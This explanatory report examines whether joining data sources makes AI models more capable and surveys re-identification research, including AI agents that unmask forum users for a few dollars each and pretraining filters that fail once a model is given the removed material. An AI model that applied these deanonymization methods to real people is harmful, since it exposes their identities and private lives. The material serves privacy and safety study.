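Many firms can use the same model. Meta lets others download Llama, and the AI search company Perplexity built its product on it. A clinic and a bookshop could each run a copy on their own computers without sharing any records, but any flaw in the model would be in both copies.

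The 17 laboratories that Korinek and Vipra counted are therefore good evidence against a monopoly in models, but much weaker evidence that data will stay apart. When someone connects their mail, bank and doctor to one assistant, their data is joined however many assistants are on the market. Whether more firms would make the world safer is a separate question.

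## Does training on more sources make a model more capable?

AI developers lose something when companies keep their data stores apart only if a model trained on all the stores would be better than models trained on each one separately. The argument that the danger comes from joining data depends on the same condition, because its premise is that the stores are complementary. Experiments can test that premise for pooled training.

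When a model trains on two sources, learning from one can help with the other, which is called transfer. For example, a model trained on a lot of Spanish needs less Portuguese text to learn Portuguese. The opposite effect, interference, occurs because a model has a fixed number of parameters, and adjusting them to predict speech can make it worse at predicting text. Models trained on many languages at once can do worse in each language for this reason, though the effect is smaller in larger models.

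A model trained on more sources can also look better just because it covers more subjects. If maths texts teach it maths and poems teach it poetry, it will do well on a test of both, even without any complementarity between the sources.

### A formula for two kinds of data

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, computer code and molecules written as strings of symbols. They started with models trained on a single kind:

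L(N, Dᵢ) = Eᵢ + Aᵢ / N^αᵢ + Bᵢ / |Dᵢ|^βᵢ

L is the loss (lower is better), N is the number of parameters, and |Dᵢ| is the number of tokens from source i. Eᵢ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data. The next term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the last is the extra loss from limited training data. The researchers estimated Eᵢ, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, αᵢ and βᵢ from the experiments.

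For a model that gets half its tokens from source i and half from source j, the formula becomes

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] / 2 − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ / N^αᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ / (|Dᵢ| + |Dⱼ|)^βᵢⱼ

The part in square brackets, divided by 2, is the average loss of two separate models, each trained on one source. Cᵢⱼ is the transfer, the most that the two sources can help each other. The last two terms are the interference. One shrinks as the model grows, and the other shrinks as the training data grows. Joint training beats separate training when Cᵢⱼ is larger than the sum of the two interference terms.

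Suppose Cᵢⱼ is 0.20 for some pair. In a model with a billion parameters, the interference terms might be 0.25 and 0.05, for a total of 0.30, so joint training raises the loss by 0.10. In a model 30 times as large, the first term might fall to 0.08. The total interference is then 0.13, and joint training lowers the loss by 0.07.

Aghajanyan and colleagues used the formula to predict that speech and text would stop competing at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed the separate speech and text models. This comes close to showing complementarity, and the test was demanding because the two separate models had twice as many parameters between them.

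The interference was visible during training. One model with 2.7 billion parameters stopped improving at speech for roughly 15,000 training steps, although its overall loss kept falling. Larger models had fewer of these pauses, so a small model's failure to gain from a second source is poor evidence about whether a large one would. But a larger model still can't benefit from combining two sources if learning one doesn't help with the other, since Cᵢⱼ is then zero.

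### Which mixtures help

The 2023 experiments always mixed two sources in equal parts, which is not how developers train language models. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, studied 52 open models whose developers had documented their training data. They sorted the data into eight kinds, such as code, books, science and legal text, and compared the models on 11 benchmarks. They then estimated how much each kind of text helps on each benchmark, and how much a pair of kinds adds beyond their separate effects.

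Programming performance depended heavily on which sources were in the training data. On one programming test, doubling the amount of data cut the avoidable part of the loss by about 27% when the mixture included code, but by only about 12% when it didn't. Among pairs of sources, code with science and code with maths had the largest positive effects, while maths with books had the clearest negative effect.

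The evidence for pair effects is much weaker than the evidence for the effects of separate kinds of data. A formula with only the separate effects explained a median of 90.6% of the variation between models not used to fit it, and adding the pairs raised this to 91.2%. The estimates also come from comparing existing models, which may differ in other ways. Hamidieh and colleagues also trained new models to check their predictions. At 150 million parameters, the mixture they predicted would be best for programming had 17% less error than an equal mixture, and the one they predicted would be worst had 22% more. But they chose these mixtures using only the separate effects, so the check doesn't confirm that any pair is complementary.

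*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) studied how much web text developers should discard. Developers usually keep only the text they judge to be good, but keeping everything can be best when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. The paper gives scaling laws for how much computing power this takes. This fits the finding that interference shrinks with scale. The result concerns more pages from the same web, though, and a different kind of source, such as a hospital's records, might behave quite differently.

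### Robots that learn from other robots

Robotics offers a better test of joining separate data sources, because each laboratory has its own robots and usually trains only on its own recordings. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 data sets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. The researchers trained models on data from nine kinds of robot arm and ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

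Pooling the recordings required putting them into a common format. The model receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", and produces seven numbers that control the gripper's position, rotation and opening. The format is only roughly common, since the same seven numbers can move two robots quite differently.

Laboratories with little data gained the most. A small model with 35 million parameters, trained on the pooled data, beat the laboratory's own method on four of five small data sets, and its average success rate was 50% higher. On large data sets, it did worse than an identical model trained only on data from the robot being tested. On Google's robot, for example, it succeeded 73% of the time, while the model trained only on that robot succeeded 92% of the time. A model with 55 billion parameters, trained on the pooled data, scored 91%. This looks like the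 interference that Aghajanyan and colleagues describe, which a larger model again mostly removed.

In one test, Google's robot attempted tasks that were missing from its own recordings but present in Bridge, a data set from a different robot, the WidowX.

| Robot data used to train the 55-billion-parameter model | Success on these tasks |
|---|---|
| Google's robot only | 27.3% |
| All the robot data except Bridge | 42.8% |
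| All the robot data | 75.8% |

Adding Bridge raised the success rate by 33 percentage points, so skills from one robot seem to carry over to another. To show complementarity, O'Neill and colleagues would also have needed to test a model trained on every robot except Google's. They didn't, though it would presumably have done badly on an arm it had never controlled. Pooling also didn't help with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where the model trained on all the robots scored 61% and the one trained only on Google's robot scored 62%.

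Combining robot data with web data had the largest effect. A model with 5 billion parameters that learned first from web images and text, and then from the robot data, completed 48.7% of the tasks borrowed from Bridge. The same model trained from scratch on the robot data completed none. A model trained only on web data couldn't do the tasks either, because it would never have learned to produce the seven numbers. A smaller model designed for robots might have learned something from the robot data alone, so the true gap is probably smaller, but this is strong evidence that the two sources complement each other.

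### The unnamed city

Pooling data could also be dangerous if it let a model infer a secret from individually harmless facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could still work out a dangerous fact from the remaining hints after every explicit statement of it had been removed from the training data.

The researchers invented names such as "City 50337" for five real cities and trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on statements giving each one's distance and direction from other places. One statement might put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. The city must then lie on a circle with a radius of about 3,100 km, centered on the point in the Atlantic opposite Sydney. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third usually shows which point is right. The researchers added small errors to the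 distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would give away the answer.

During training, the researchers never told the model that City 50337 was Paris or asked it to identify a city. Afterwards they asked it what City 50337 was, without showing it any distances or letting it write out its reasoning. Across ten trained models and all five cities, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. It also often picked a food from the right country, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

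The documents clearly complement each other here, because three distances together can identify a city when one alone cannot. The answer also depended on geography that GPT-3.5 had learned earlier from other text, since someone who had never seen a map could not work out "Paris" from any number of distances.

The models did less well on the other tasks. Models trained on single coin flips could often distinguish a coin that landed heads 70% of the time from one at 80%, which takes at least 122 flips to do with 90% confidence. But when the researchers mixed the outputs of two mathematical functions without naming either, GPT-3.5 usually failed to identify both, though it did better than chance. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that models of the time could infer the much more complicated facts that matter for safety in this way. That judgement may well be out of date, because GPT-4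 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and models have improved greatly since.

GPT-3.5 essentially failed to find the cities when given up to 200 of the statements directly in its input, which is similar to joining sources when the model is used. Training on the statements worked better. That advantage has probably disappeared, because a current model can reason in steps or run code to find where the circles cross.

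### Modules trained apart

The FlexOlmo experiment joined seven closed data sets without moving them, by combining modules that each owner could train alone. The public model averaged 42.4 across all the tests and the combined model 52.4, a gain of 24%. In a smaller experiment with three closed sets, the average rose from 36.9 to 47.8, or 30%. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 41%, which doesn't match either pair of averages.

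Most of this gain is coverage.

| Tests | Public model | Best model trained on one closed set | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |

The public model was very poor at mathematics, and the combined model was good at it because one of its modules had been trained on mathematics. That module's owner could have scored even higher in mathematics without joining the combined model. Picking the best separate model for each of the 11 groups of tests would give an average score of 51.8, only 0.6 points below the combined model.

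The difference was larger on some groups. The combined model beat every separate model on eight of the 11 groups, by up to 3.9 points, and lost on mathematics, poetry and programming by about 4 to 5 points. The general knowledge results are the best evidence that the data sets complement each other. Only two of the seven closed sets improved on the public model there, by 0.6 and 0.2 points, but the combined model improved on it by 4.5. Even this comparison is biased towards the combined model, which has 37 billion parameters, while each of the others has 7 billion.

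In the smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues also compared their method with training one model on all the data together. The pooled model scored 51.5, against 47.8 for the combined modules, but it used twice as much computing power. A pooled model limited to the same computing power as the modules, and so to half the data, scored 46.3. Owners who refuse to hand over their data can therefore still give a joint model most of the benefit by training a module. This weakens the forecast that competition will keep capabilities separate, because a company can keep its records private and still share what a model learned from them.

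### Taking a source away

Removing a source from a large training mixture shows what it contributed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others after filtering out documents about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

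The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and on one version of the test they did no better than guessing. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the subject, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards that a developer adds after training.

Unlike GPT-3.5, which had inferred Paris from clues, these models apparently didn't reconstruct the missing knowledge from the documents that remained. That is reassuring, but GPT-3.5 had thousands of clean clues about each city, and the leftover hints about biology were presumably much rarer and messier. A larger model might infer more from them.

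The filter had one major weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage about as well as an unfiltered model did. Keeping a source out of pooled training therefore does little if the system can look up the same material when it runs.

Later experiments found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, sometimes deleting single words from a document and keeping the rest. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. It still did well on subjects such as biology. A larger unfiltered model learns more from each source, so removing a source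 reduces its capability more.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models that learn from protein sequences. Removing one class of proteins hurt predictions about that class and left the others almost unchanged. The damage again grew with model size, although someone with the missing data could easily reverse it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made reversal harder by mixing in training steps that worsened the model's predictions of medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

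Removing a subject from the training data mostly damaged the model within that subject, as one would expect if the sources' contributions more or less add up. This is evidence against a strong version of the joining argument. If every source made all the others much more valuable, removing one should have damaged the model broadly.

### More records or more kinds of records

Economists distinguish returns to scale, which come from more data of the same kind, from returns to scope, which come from different kinds of data about the same thing. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days patients will stay, and its average error is

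error = floor + k / √n

Here n is the number of past patients, and k measures how much patients vary. With 10,000 patients, the floor might be 2 days and the second term 1 day. Four times as many patients would halve the second term to 0.5 days, and 16 times as many would reduce it to 0.25. But the error would never fall below 2 days, however many patients were added, because the floor comes from things the hospital doesn't record, such as whether anyone can look after the patient at home. A second kind of record that contained this information might lower the floor to 1.5 days.

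Adding more kinds of data doesn't always help, though. If the hospital had only 50 patients, a model with hundreds of facts about each of them would find many patterns that were pure coincidence. New kinds of data are most useful when records are already plentiful, so scale and scope can complement each other.

In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Patrick Bajari and three other economists studied whether more data improved Amazon's weekly sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, although each extra week helped less than the one before. Having more products in the same category mostly didn't help. So even with one kind of data, the benefit depends on whether the added data covers more time or more products. A long history of umbrella sales shows how demand changes with the seasons, while sales data for a thousand other umbrella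 models may add very little. The study doesn't show what Amazon would gain from a new kind of data, such as its customers' calendars.

People who want to open up private data often point to how much of it there is. IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay from a US think tank, compares the roughly 180 terabytes of text behind one of Meta's largest models with the world's roughly 180 zettabytes of data, a billion times more. IFP argues that AI is limited by access to data rather than by how much exists, and proposes a government programme that would let owners contribute data without losing control of it.

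The comparison is striking, but it is little help in estimating how much models would improve. A factory sensor that reports the same temperature every second, for example, produces many bytes but almost no information. IFP makes a stronger case when it cites the quality of health records and bank transactions, but it doesn't measure how much a model would gain from them. It also attributes past leaps in AI mainly to larger data sets, which fits poorly with the recent gains from reinforcement learning and better algorithms.

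### From household robots to dangerous abilities

None of these experiments measured a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues came closest, but their test uses factual questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and knowing facts about a subject is much easier than carrying out a difficult laboratory project. Even as a test of knowledge, it needed correcting, because always choosing the longest answer would have got 46% of the original questions right. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

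In these experiments, sources complemented each other strongly when a general one was combined with a specialised one. Web data made the robot recordings usable, and ordinary geography let a model name a city from a list of distances. The benefit was small when Shi and colleagues combined seven specialised sets on top of a public model, averaging 0.6 points and reaching about 4 at most. If pooled training ever does produce a dangerous ability, it seems likelier to come from adding one very good specialised data set to a capable model already trained on the public web than from combining everyone's records.

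Both sides would then be partly right. The specialised data would matter, as the joining argument requires, but a single model would already contain most of what else is needed. The number of data stores would also be a poor measure of risk, because one store with the right data could matter more than a hundred others.

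## What joined records reveal about people

Someone can learn what treatment R. Okafor received by matching the hospital's records with the phone company's log, without training a model. This is record linkage, which means finding the entries in different data stores that concern the same person. It can reveal a great deal about who people are and where they have been, but there is much less evidence that it helps predict what they will do.

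### Matching patients with phones

Two data sources can be linked only if they share some information. The hospital's research table and the phone log share only arrival times, which differ by five minutes, perhaps because patients have to walk from the car park to the desk. Anyone joining them must therefore choose a tolerance, such as ten minutes. A wider tolerance would catch more true matches but also let in more false ones.

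The next step is to score every possible pair. A rare coincidence is better evidence than a common one, so a simple rule might give each matching arrival a weight of 1/k, where k is the number of phones that arrived at that time. A match on the morning of 3 March, when two phones arrived, counts 0.5, and a match on the afternoon of 20 March, when only one arrived, counts 1.

| | R. Okafor's phone | L. Brandt's phone |
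|---|---|---|
| Patient 17 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Patient 22 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each match makes the next one easier by ruling out a candidate. Patient 17 fits Okafor much better than Brandt. Patient 22 fits both phones equally well, so a careful analyst would leave that record unmatched at first. But once Okafor is matched to patient 17, only Brandt is left for patient 22, and the table shows that Brandt came for physiotherapy.

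This is a simplified version of the scoring that Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) applied to film ratings in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. They also required the best match to score much higher than the second-best. Even a match that meets this requirement can be wrong. Okafor might have driven a relative to both appointments, and the relative might have left her phone at home.

A larger data store contains more people who match a set of clues by chance, but each independent clue rules out many of them, as in Ohm's comparison to Twenty Questions. If only one unrelated person in a hundred fits each clue, identifying someone in a store a hundred times larger takes just one more clue. Real clues are often less independent. For example, colleagues who take the same bus every morning will match each other repeatedly.

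### A postal area, a birth date and a sex

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, once matched a Massachusetts hospital database without names to a public list of voters. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimates from 1990 census data that 87% of Americans, 216 million out of 248 million, were probably the only person with their combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth, and so could be exposed by such a match. Her estimate falls to 53% when the ZIP code is replaced by the town and 18% when it is replaced by the county, according to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*.

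Rough arithmetic makes 87% look plausible. The United States has about 33,000 postal areas. Eighty years contain 29,200 birth dates, ignoring leap days, and there are two sexes:

33,000 × 29,200 × 2 ≈ 1.93 billion cells
340 million people / 1.93 billion cells ≈ 0.18 people per cell

If people fell into these cells at random, each person would have about an 84% chance (e^(−0.18)) of being alone in their cell. With slightly different round numbers, American Scientist (2014) gets 87%, but calls the calculation a crude approximation because real people cluster by age and place. Clustering lowers the share considerably. If everyone lived in half of the postal areas, there would be 0.35 people per cell in those areas, and only 70% of people would be alone in theirs.

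Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, allowed for this by counting the men and women of each age in 33,233 postal areas. He had to estimate exact birthdays, which the census doesn't publish, so he assumed that births fall evenly through the year. If n people share a postal area, a sex and a year of birth, the expected number with a birthday to themselves is

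n × (364/365)^(n − 1)

The median American under 50 belonged to a group of about 200 people, of whom 116, or 58%, would share a birthday with no one else in the group. Older people belong to smaller groups, so they are easier to pick out. Golle found that 61% of the whole population was unique in 1990 and 63% in 2000.

Golle couldn't explain the gap between his 61% and Sweeney's 87%, because he lacked details of her method. He suspected that the 1990 data caused it, since the only tables by postal area covered a sample of people and grouped their ages into five-year bands. Golle's estimate seems safer to use, because he describes his method fully enough for others to repeat it.

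People who aren't unique may still share their details with only a few others. If records list county instead of postal area, along with sex and full date of birth, only 14.8% of Americans are unique, but 43.6% are in a group of five or fewer. Removing the day and month of birth helps much more. If a hospital publishes only the year of birth, along with sex and postal area, the share of unique people falls from 63% to 0.2%.

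### Film ratings and phone traces

Removing detail works for birth dates because there are few fields to protect. A table of film ratings has thousands of fields, one for each film, and hardly any two people rate the same films on the same days. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million ratings from about 480,000 subscribers, without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov calculated that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings could identify the right record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of subscribers, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

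These percentages assume that the snoop already knows the ratings, so they don't mean that anyone could name 99% of Netflix's subscribers. When Narayanan and Shmatikov tried public profiles from a few dozen IMDb users, they found two matches, the same two that begin Ohm's chain. These scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate, whereas almost none of the others exceeded 2. For one of the two, the private Netflix ratings suggested political and religious views that his public ratings had not revealed. But the sample is too small to show what share of IMDb's users someone could find this way.

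The second source can be a conversation rather than a data store. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that chatting with a colleague about films might supply enough ratings to identify that colleague's record. Film ratings and knowledge of who gave them are complementary, but a company can't keep its data separate from everything its customers say at work.

Phones leave similar traces. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four points, each a place and a time, single out 95% of people in mobile phone data. The figure varies by place. In Shenzhen, China, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75%, and that more points raised this only to about 80%. People who make few calls leave fewer points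 to match.

A larger dataset gives people little protection against being singled out. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* used three months of phone records from a million people. Three location points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. Even two points singled out 69% of the million.

A singled-out trace still has no name on it. In the hypothetical city, the bank could supply one, because four card payments in shops record four places and times under a customer's name. Matching those payments to the trace would also reveal everywhere else the phone had been, including places where its owner paid cash or bought nothing.

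### What language models add

These methods need data organized in columns. If someone writes on a forum that their commute got worse when the lab moved, the post has no column for employer or town. Until recently, a person had to read such a post to use it, but now a language model can do that.

Lermen and colleagues tested how well. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own profiles on LinkedIn. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and asked an AI agent with web search who the person was. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Researchers use two measures for this kind of result:

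recall = correct names / all targets = 226 / 338 = 67%
precision = correct names / all names given = 226 / 251 = 90%

Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000. At 99% precision, language models found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for the Netflix method adapted to use facts such as employers and cities.

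The people in both tests had linked their accounts publicly, so they may not have been trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most. They also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the scientists and was probably wrong about two more, though the researchers couldn't be certain.

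Matching also depended heavily on how much information overlapped. In a test that used only what Reddit users wrote about films, the models matched, at 90% precision, 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. So even a model that reasons well needs enough clues, and joining more sources would supply them.

These matching tests mostly assumed that the right person was somewhere among the candidates. Real searches often have no such guarantee. Let π be the share of targets who really are among the candidates. Then

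precision = πT / [πT + πW + (1 − π)F]

Here T is the share of findable targets the system names correctly, W is the share of them it names wrongly, and F is the share of unfindable targets for whom it still names someone. Suppose T is 50% and W and F are each 1%. If every target is findable, precision is 98%. If only one in a hundred is, precision falls to 33%, so two out of three names the system gives are wrong. A system can avoid this by guessing less often. In one of the Reddit tests, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system could find about 9% of the findable people at 90% precision even when only one target in 10,000 had a match.

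The models mostly relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, so the main change is in cost.

### One company's search log

A model can also build a profile of someone from a single dataset. In 2006 the internet company AOL released more than 20 million searches by about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Twenty years later, a blogger gave some users' searches to Claude and asked for a summary of each user. Claude inferred details such as a user's home town, approximate age, likely job, illnesses and marital troubles, and quoted searches as evidence. The blogger needed no special software and read the searches only after Claude had summarized them.

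Nobody compared the summaries with the users' real lives, so the test shows that Claude can cheaply write a plausible file, but not how often the file is right. Claude tended to assume that one person had made all of an account's searches. It also inferred that one user had inner struggles because searches about Catholic saints appeared alongside searches about gay male models, although a devout gay Catholic may feel no conflict. Since the leak is old and famous, Claude's training data probably included the searches, even if it recognised only the best-known users.

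Still, the blogger used only one company's log. This supports Yank-Jacobs's argument that cheap analysis strengthens surveillance even when nobody joins more data. Search histories may be unusually revealing, because people type in their worries. A bank's payment records would probably reveal less about someone's marriage.

### Forecasting individual lives

Knowing a person's past doesn't necessarily make their future predictable. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that tested this, the Fragile Families Challenge. The 160 teams received up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 American families, gathered between a child's birth and ninth birthday. For half of the families, they also saw six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family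 had faced eviction. They then had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

The organisers scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

On the R² scale, a perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for everyone (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). A simple model using four facts about each family did almost as well as the best entries.

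We can learn little from that contest about governments' linked records, because it covered only 4,242 families and most of the facts came from interviews. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues joined Danish national records of jobs, income, home districts and hospital visits. They turned each person's life into a sequence of events and trained a model called life2vec on more than two million of these sequences. One task was to predict which people between their thirties and mid-fifties would die within four years.

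The table compares life2vec with simpler methods. The correlation score is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Method | Correlation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Life tables (average death rates) | 0.06 | 56% |
| Logistic regression | 0.15 | 64% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.37 | 78% |
| life2vec | 0.41 | 79% |

The joined records clearly hold far more information about early death than average death rates do. But logistic regression and the neural network were trained on the same records as life2vec, so the whole difference between 0.15 and 0.41 comes from a better method. The comparison also doesn't test whether health and job records complement each other, because it doesn't show how accurate predictions from the health records would be without the job records.

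An accuracy of 79% is also less useful than it sounds. The measure gives deaths and survivals equal weight, so always guessing survival would score only 50%. Suppose one person in 100 dies within the four years, and a model is right about 79% of those who die and 79% of those who survive. Among 100,000 people, it would predict death for 790 who die and 20,790 who survive, so more than 96% of its predictions of death would be wrong.

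A Dutch contest called PreFer directly tested the effect of joining two data sources. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). One source, the national registers, covered about six million people's families, taxes, education, work, benefits and housing, but not their medical treatment. The other was a survey that had asked people whether they wanted children, but outcomes were known for only 1,382 of them.

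The organisers combined precision and recall into a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Information used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| A few basic facts from the registers, such as age and partner | 0.19 |
| All the registers | 0.59 |
| One survey answer about wanting children | 0.64 |
| The whole survey | 0.76 |

Predictions from the registers scored three times as high as predictions from the basic facts. But the best register model found only 64% of the people who had a child, and 45% of the people it predicted would have one didn't. The survey and register scores aren't quite comparable, because births were more common among the people surveyed. When Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey's score fell to 0.63, still slightly above the score for the registers of the whole country.

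Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available. The gain is modest, and some of it could be luck, because the survey's test group had fewer than 400 people. F1 can't exceed 1, so the two models' separate scores shouldn't be expected to add up, but the two sources still seem to overlap a good deal.

Data on more people wouldn't have helped much either, since the register model barely improved after its first 100,000 training examples. Some of the remaining error comes from chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and estimated that even a forecaster who knew everyone's plans could score only 0.88 to 0.96 on the registers' population. Most of the gap between 0.59 and that range must come from missing facts, imperfect methods and other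 kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner.

### What newer models might change

Linking records can give whoever holds them a person's name, their movements and, if the log also covers other people's movements, the people they meet. Amodei's claim that scattered data can add up to a picture of someone's life therefore looks right about the past and the present, and a blackmailer rarely needs to know more. But neither the Danish nor the Dutch records have produced reliable forecasts of individual lives.

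Identification will probably keep getting easier. In the LinkedIn test, letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer raised the share of matches found at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%. OpenAI has since released much better models.

It is harder to say whether newer models will improve forecasts. Among the PreFer entries, submitted in 2024, a language model and a transformer trained on life histories both scored 0.57 on the registers, just below an older method that combines many decision trees. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on about 65,000 people's life histories that beat traditional models across 18 tasks. That result is encouraging, but a model can beat traditional ones and still be wrong about most individuals.

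New kinds of data may matter more than better models. The Dutch registers lacked people's intentions, and a single survey question revealed a lot about them. Many people now tell a search engine or a chatbot what they are planning, often before they tell their families. Combining those messages with the registers might give a model much of the information the survey question provided, but the model still couldn't predict in 2020 which couples would conceive in their first month of trying and which would still be trying three years later.

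## Governments that join their databases

Government agencies such as tax and immigration offices don't compete for customers, so commercial rivalry does little to stop a government from joining their records. Governments can also order people to supply the records. Denmark and the Netherlands have registers that link data on their whole populations, which researchers can use under strict conditions. The United States has no equivalent, and its politicians and judges have argued for 60 years about whether it should have one.

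### Two plans that Congress stopped

In 1965 a committee led by Richard Ruggles, an economist at Yale University, proposed what became known as the National Data Center, where researchers could combine data from many federal agencies. Its supporters wanted better statistics, not files on individuals. But linking records for research requires knowing which ones belong to the same person, and anyone who knows that can also look up an individual. Congressman Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on this danger in 1966, the press covered the story, and Congress never approved the centre. In 1974, after the Watergate scandal, Congress passed the Privacy Act, which restricts how federal agencies share records about people without their consent.

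Total Information Awareness, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2002, was designed from the start to use data about individuals. Its developers hoped to find terrorist plots by searching travel bookings, payments, medical files and other records for suspicious patterns. Congress cut off its funding in September 2003 after a public outcry. But the law made an exception for foreign intelligence tools, and the journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts of the programme had moved to the National Security Agency (NSA).

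Politics stopped both plans before anyone found out whether the technology would have worked.

### Ellison's national database

Larry Ellison, co-founder of the database company Oracle, argued for joining government data at a conference in Dubai in February 2025. *Oracle CTO* (World Governments Summit, 2025) quotes him calling the unification of all national data "the missing link" for AI. *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports his complaint that a country's data sits in 3,000 databases instead of one. He said that if health records, test results and genomes were in one place, a model could help doctors diagnose earlier and treat better, and that it could also uncover fraud against the government.

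Oracle would profit from such a project, but that doesn't make him wrong. In fraud control, some data sources are clearly more useful together. For example, matching a list of pensions with a register of deaths can reveal payments to the dead. But an ordinary program can do this, so the example supports joining the lists more than it supports giving them to an AI model.

The medical case is plausible too, although Ellison offered no measurements. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that a diagnostic system needs data from patients like those it will serve. Even records from another hospital in the same country might make the system worse.

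Ellison also seems to have overstated the need for a single database. A model can query many databases as it works, which lets each agency refuse or log a request. One central copy is a much better target for hackers. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that two months before Ellison spoke, US officials had blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government for a major break-in at the Treasury. Chatham House adds that a later government can revoke privacy rules. If it bans something that used to be legal, such as abortion, old records could identify the people who did it.

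### Tax records for immigration officers

Five weeks after Ellison's talk, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (White House, 2025). It directed agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, allow agencies to combine those records, and rescind within 30 days any guidance that hindered this sharing. It also required "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data held by outside companies. The stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse, and the order doesn't mention AI. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, argues that the order goes against good security practice and helps with deportations.

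A president can cancel an agency's guidance but not an Act of Congress, and the order applied only as far as the law allowed. The dispute therefore went to court.

Federal law keeps tax records confidential but lets the tax agency (IRS) disclose some information for criminal investigations. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2025, the immigration enforcement agency (ICE) sent the IRS a file on about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses. The IRS compared the file with its own records and returned 47,289 addresses, for about 3.7% of the people.

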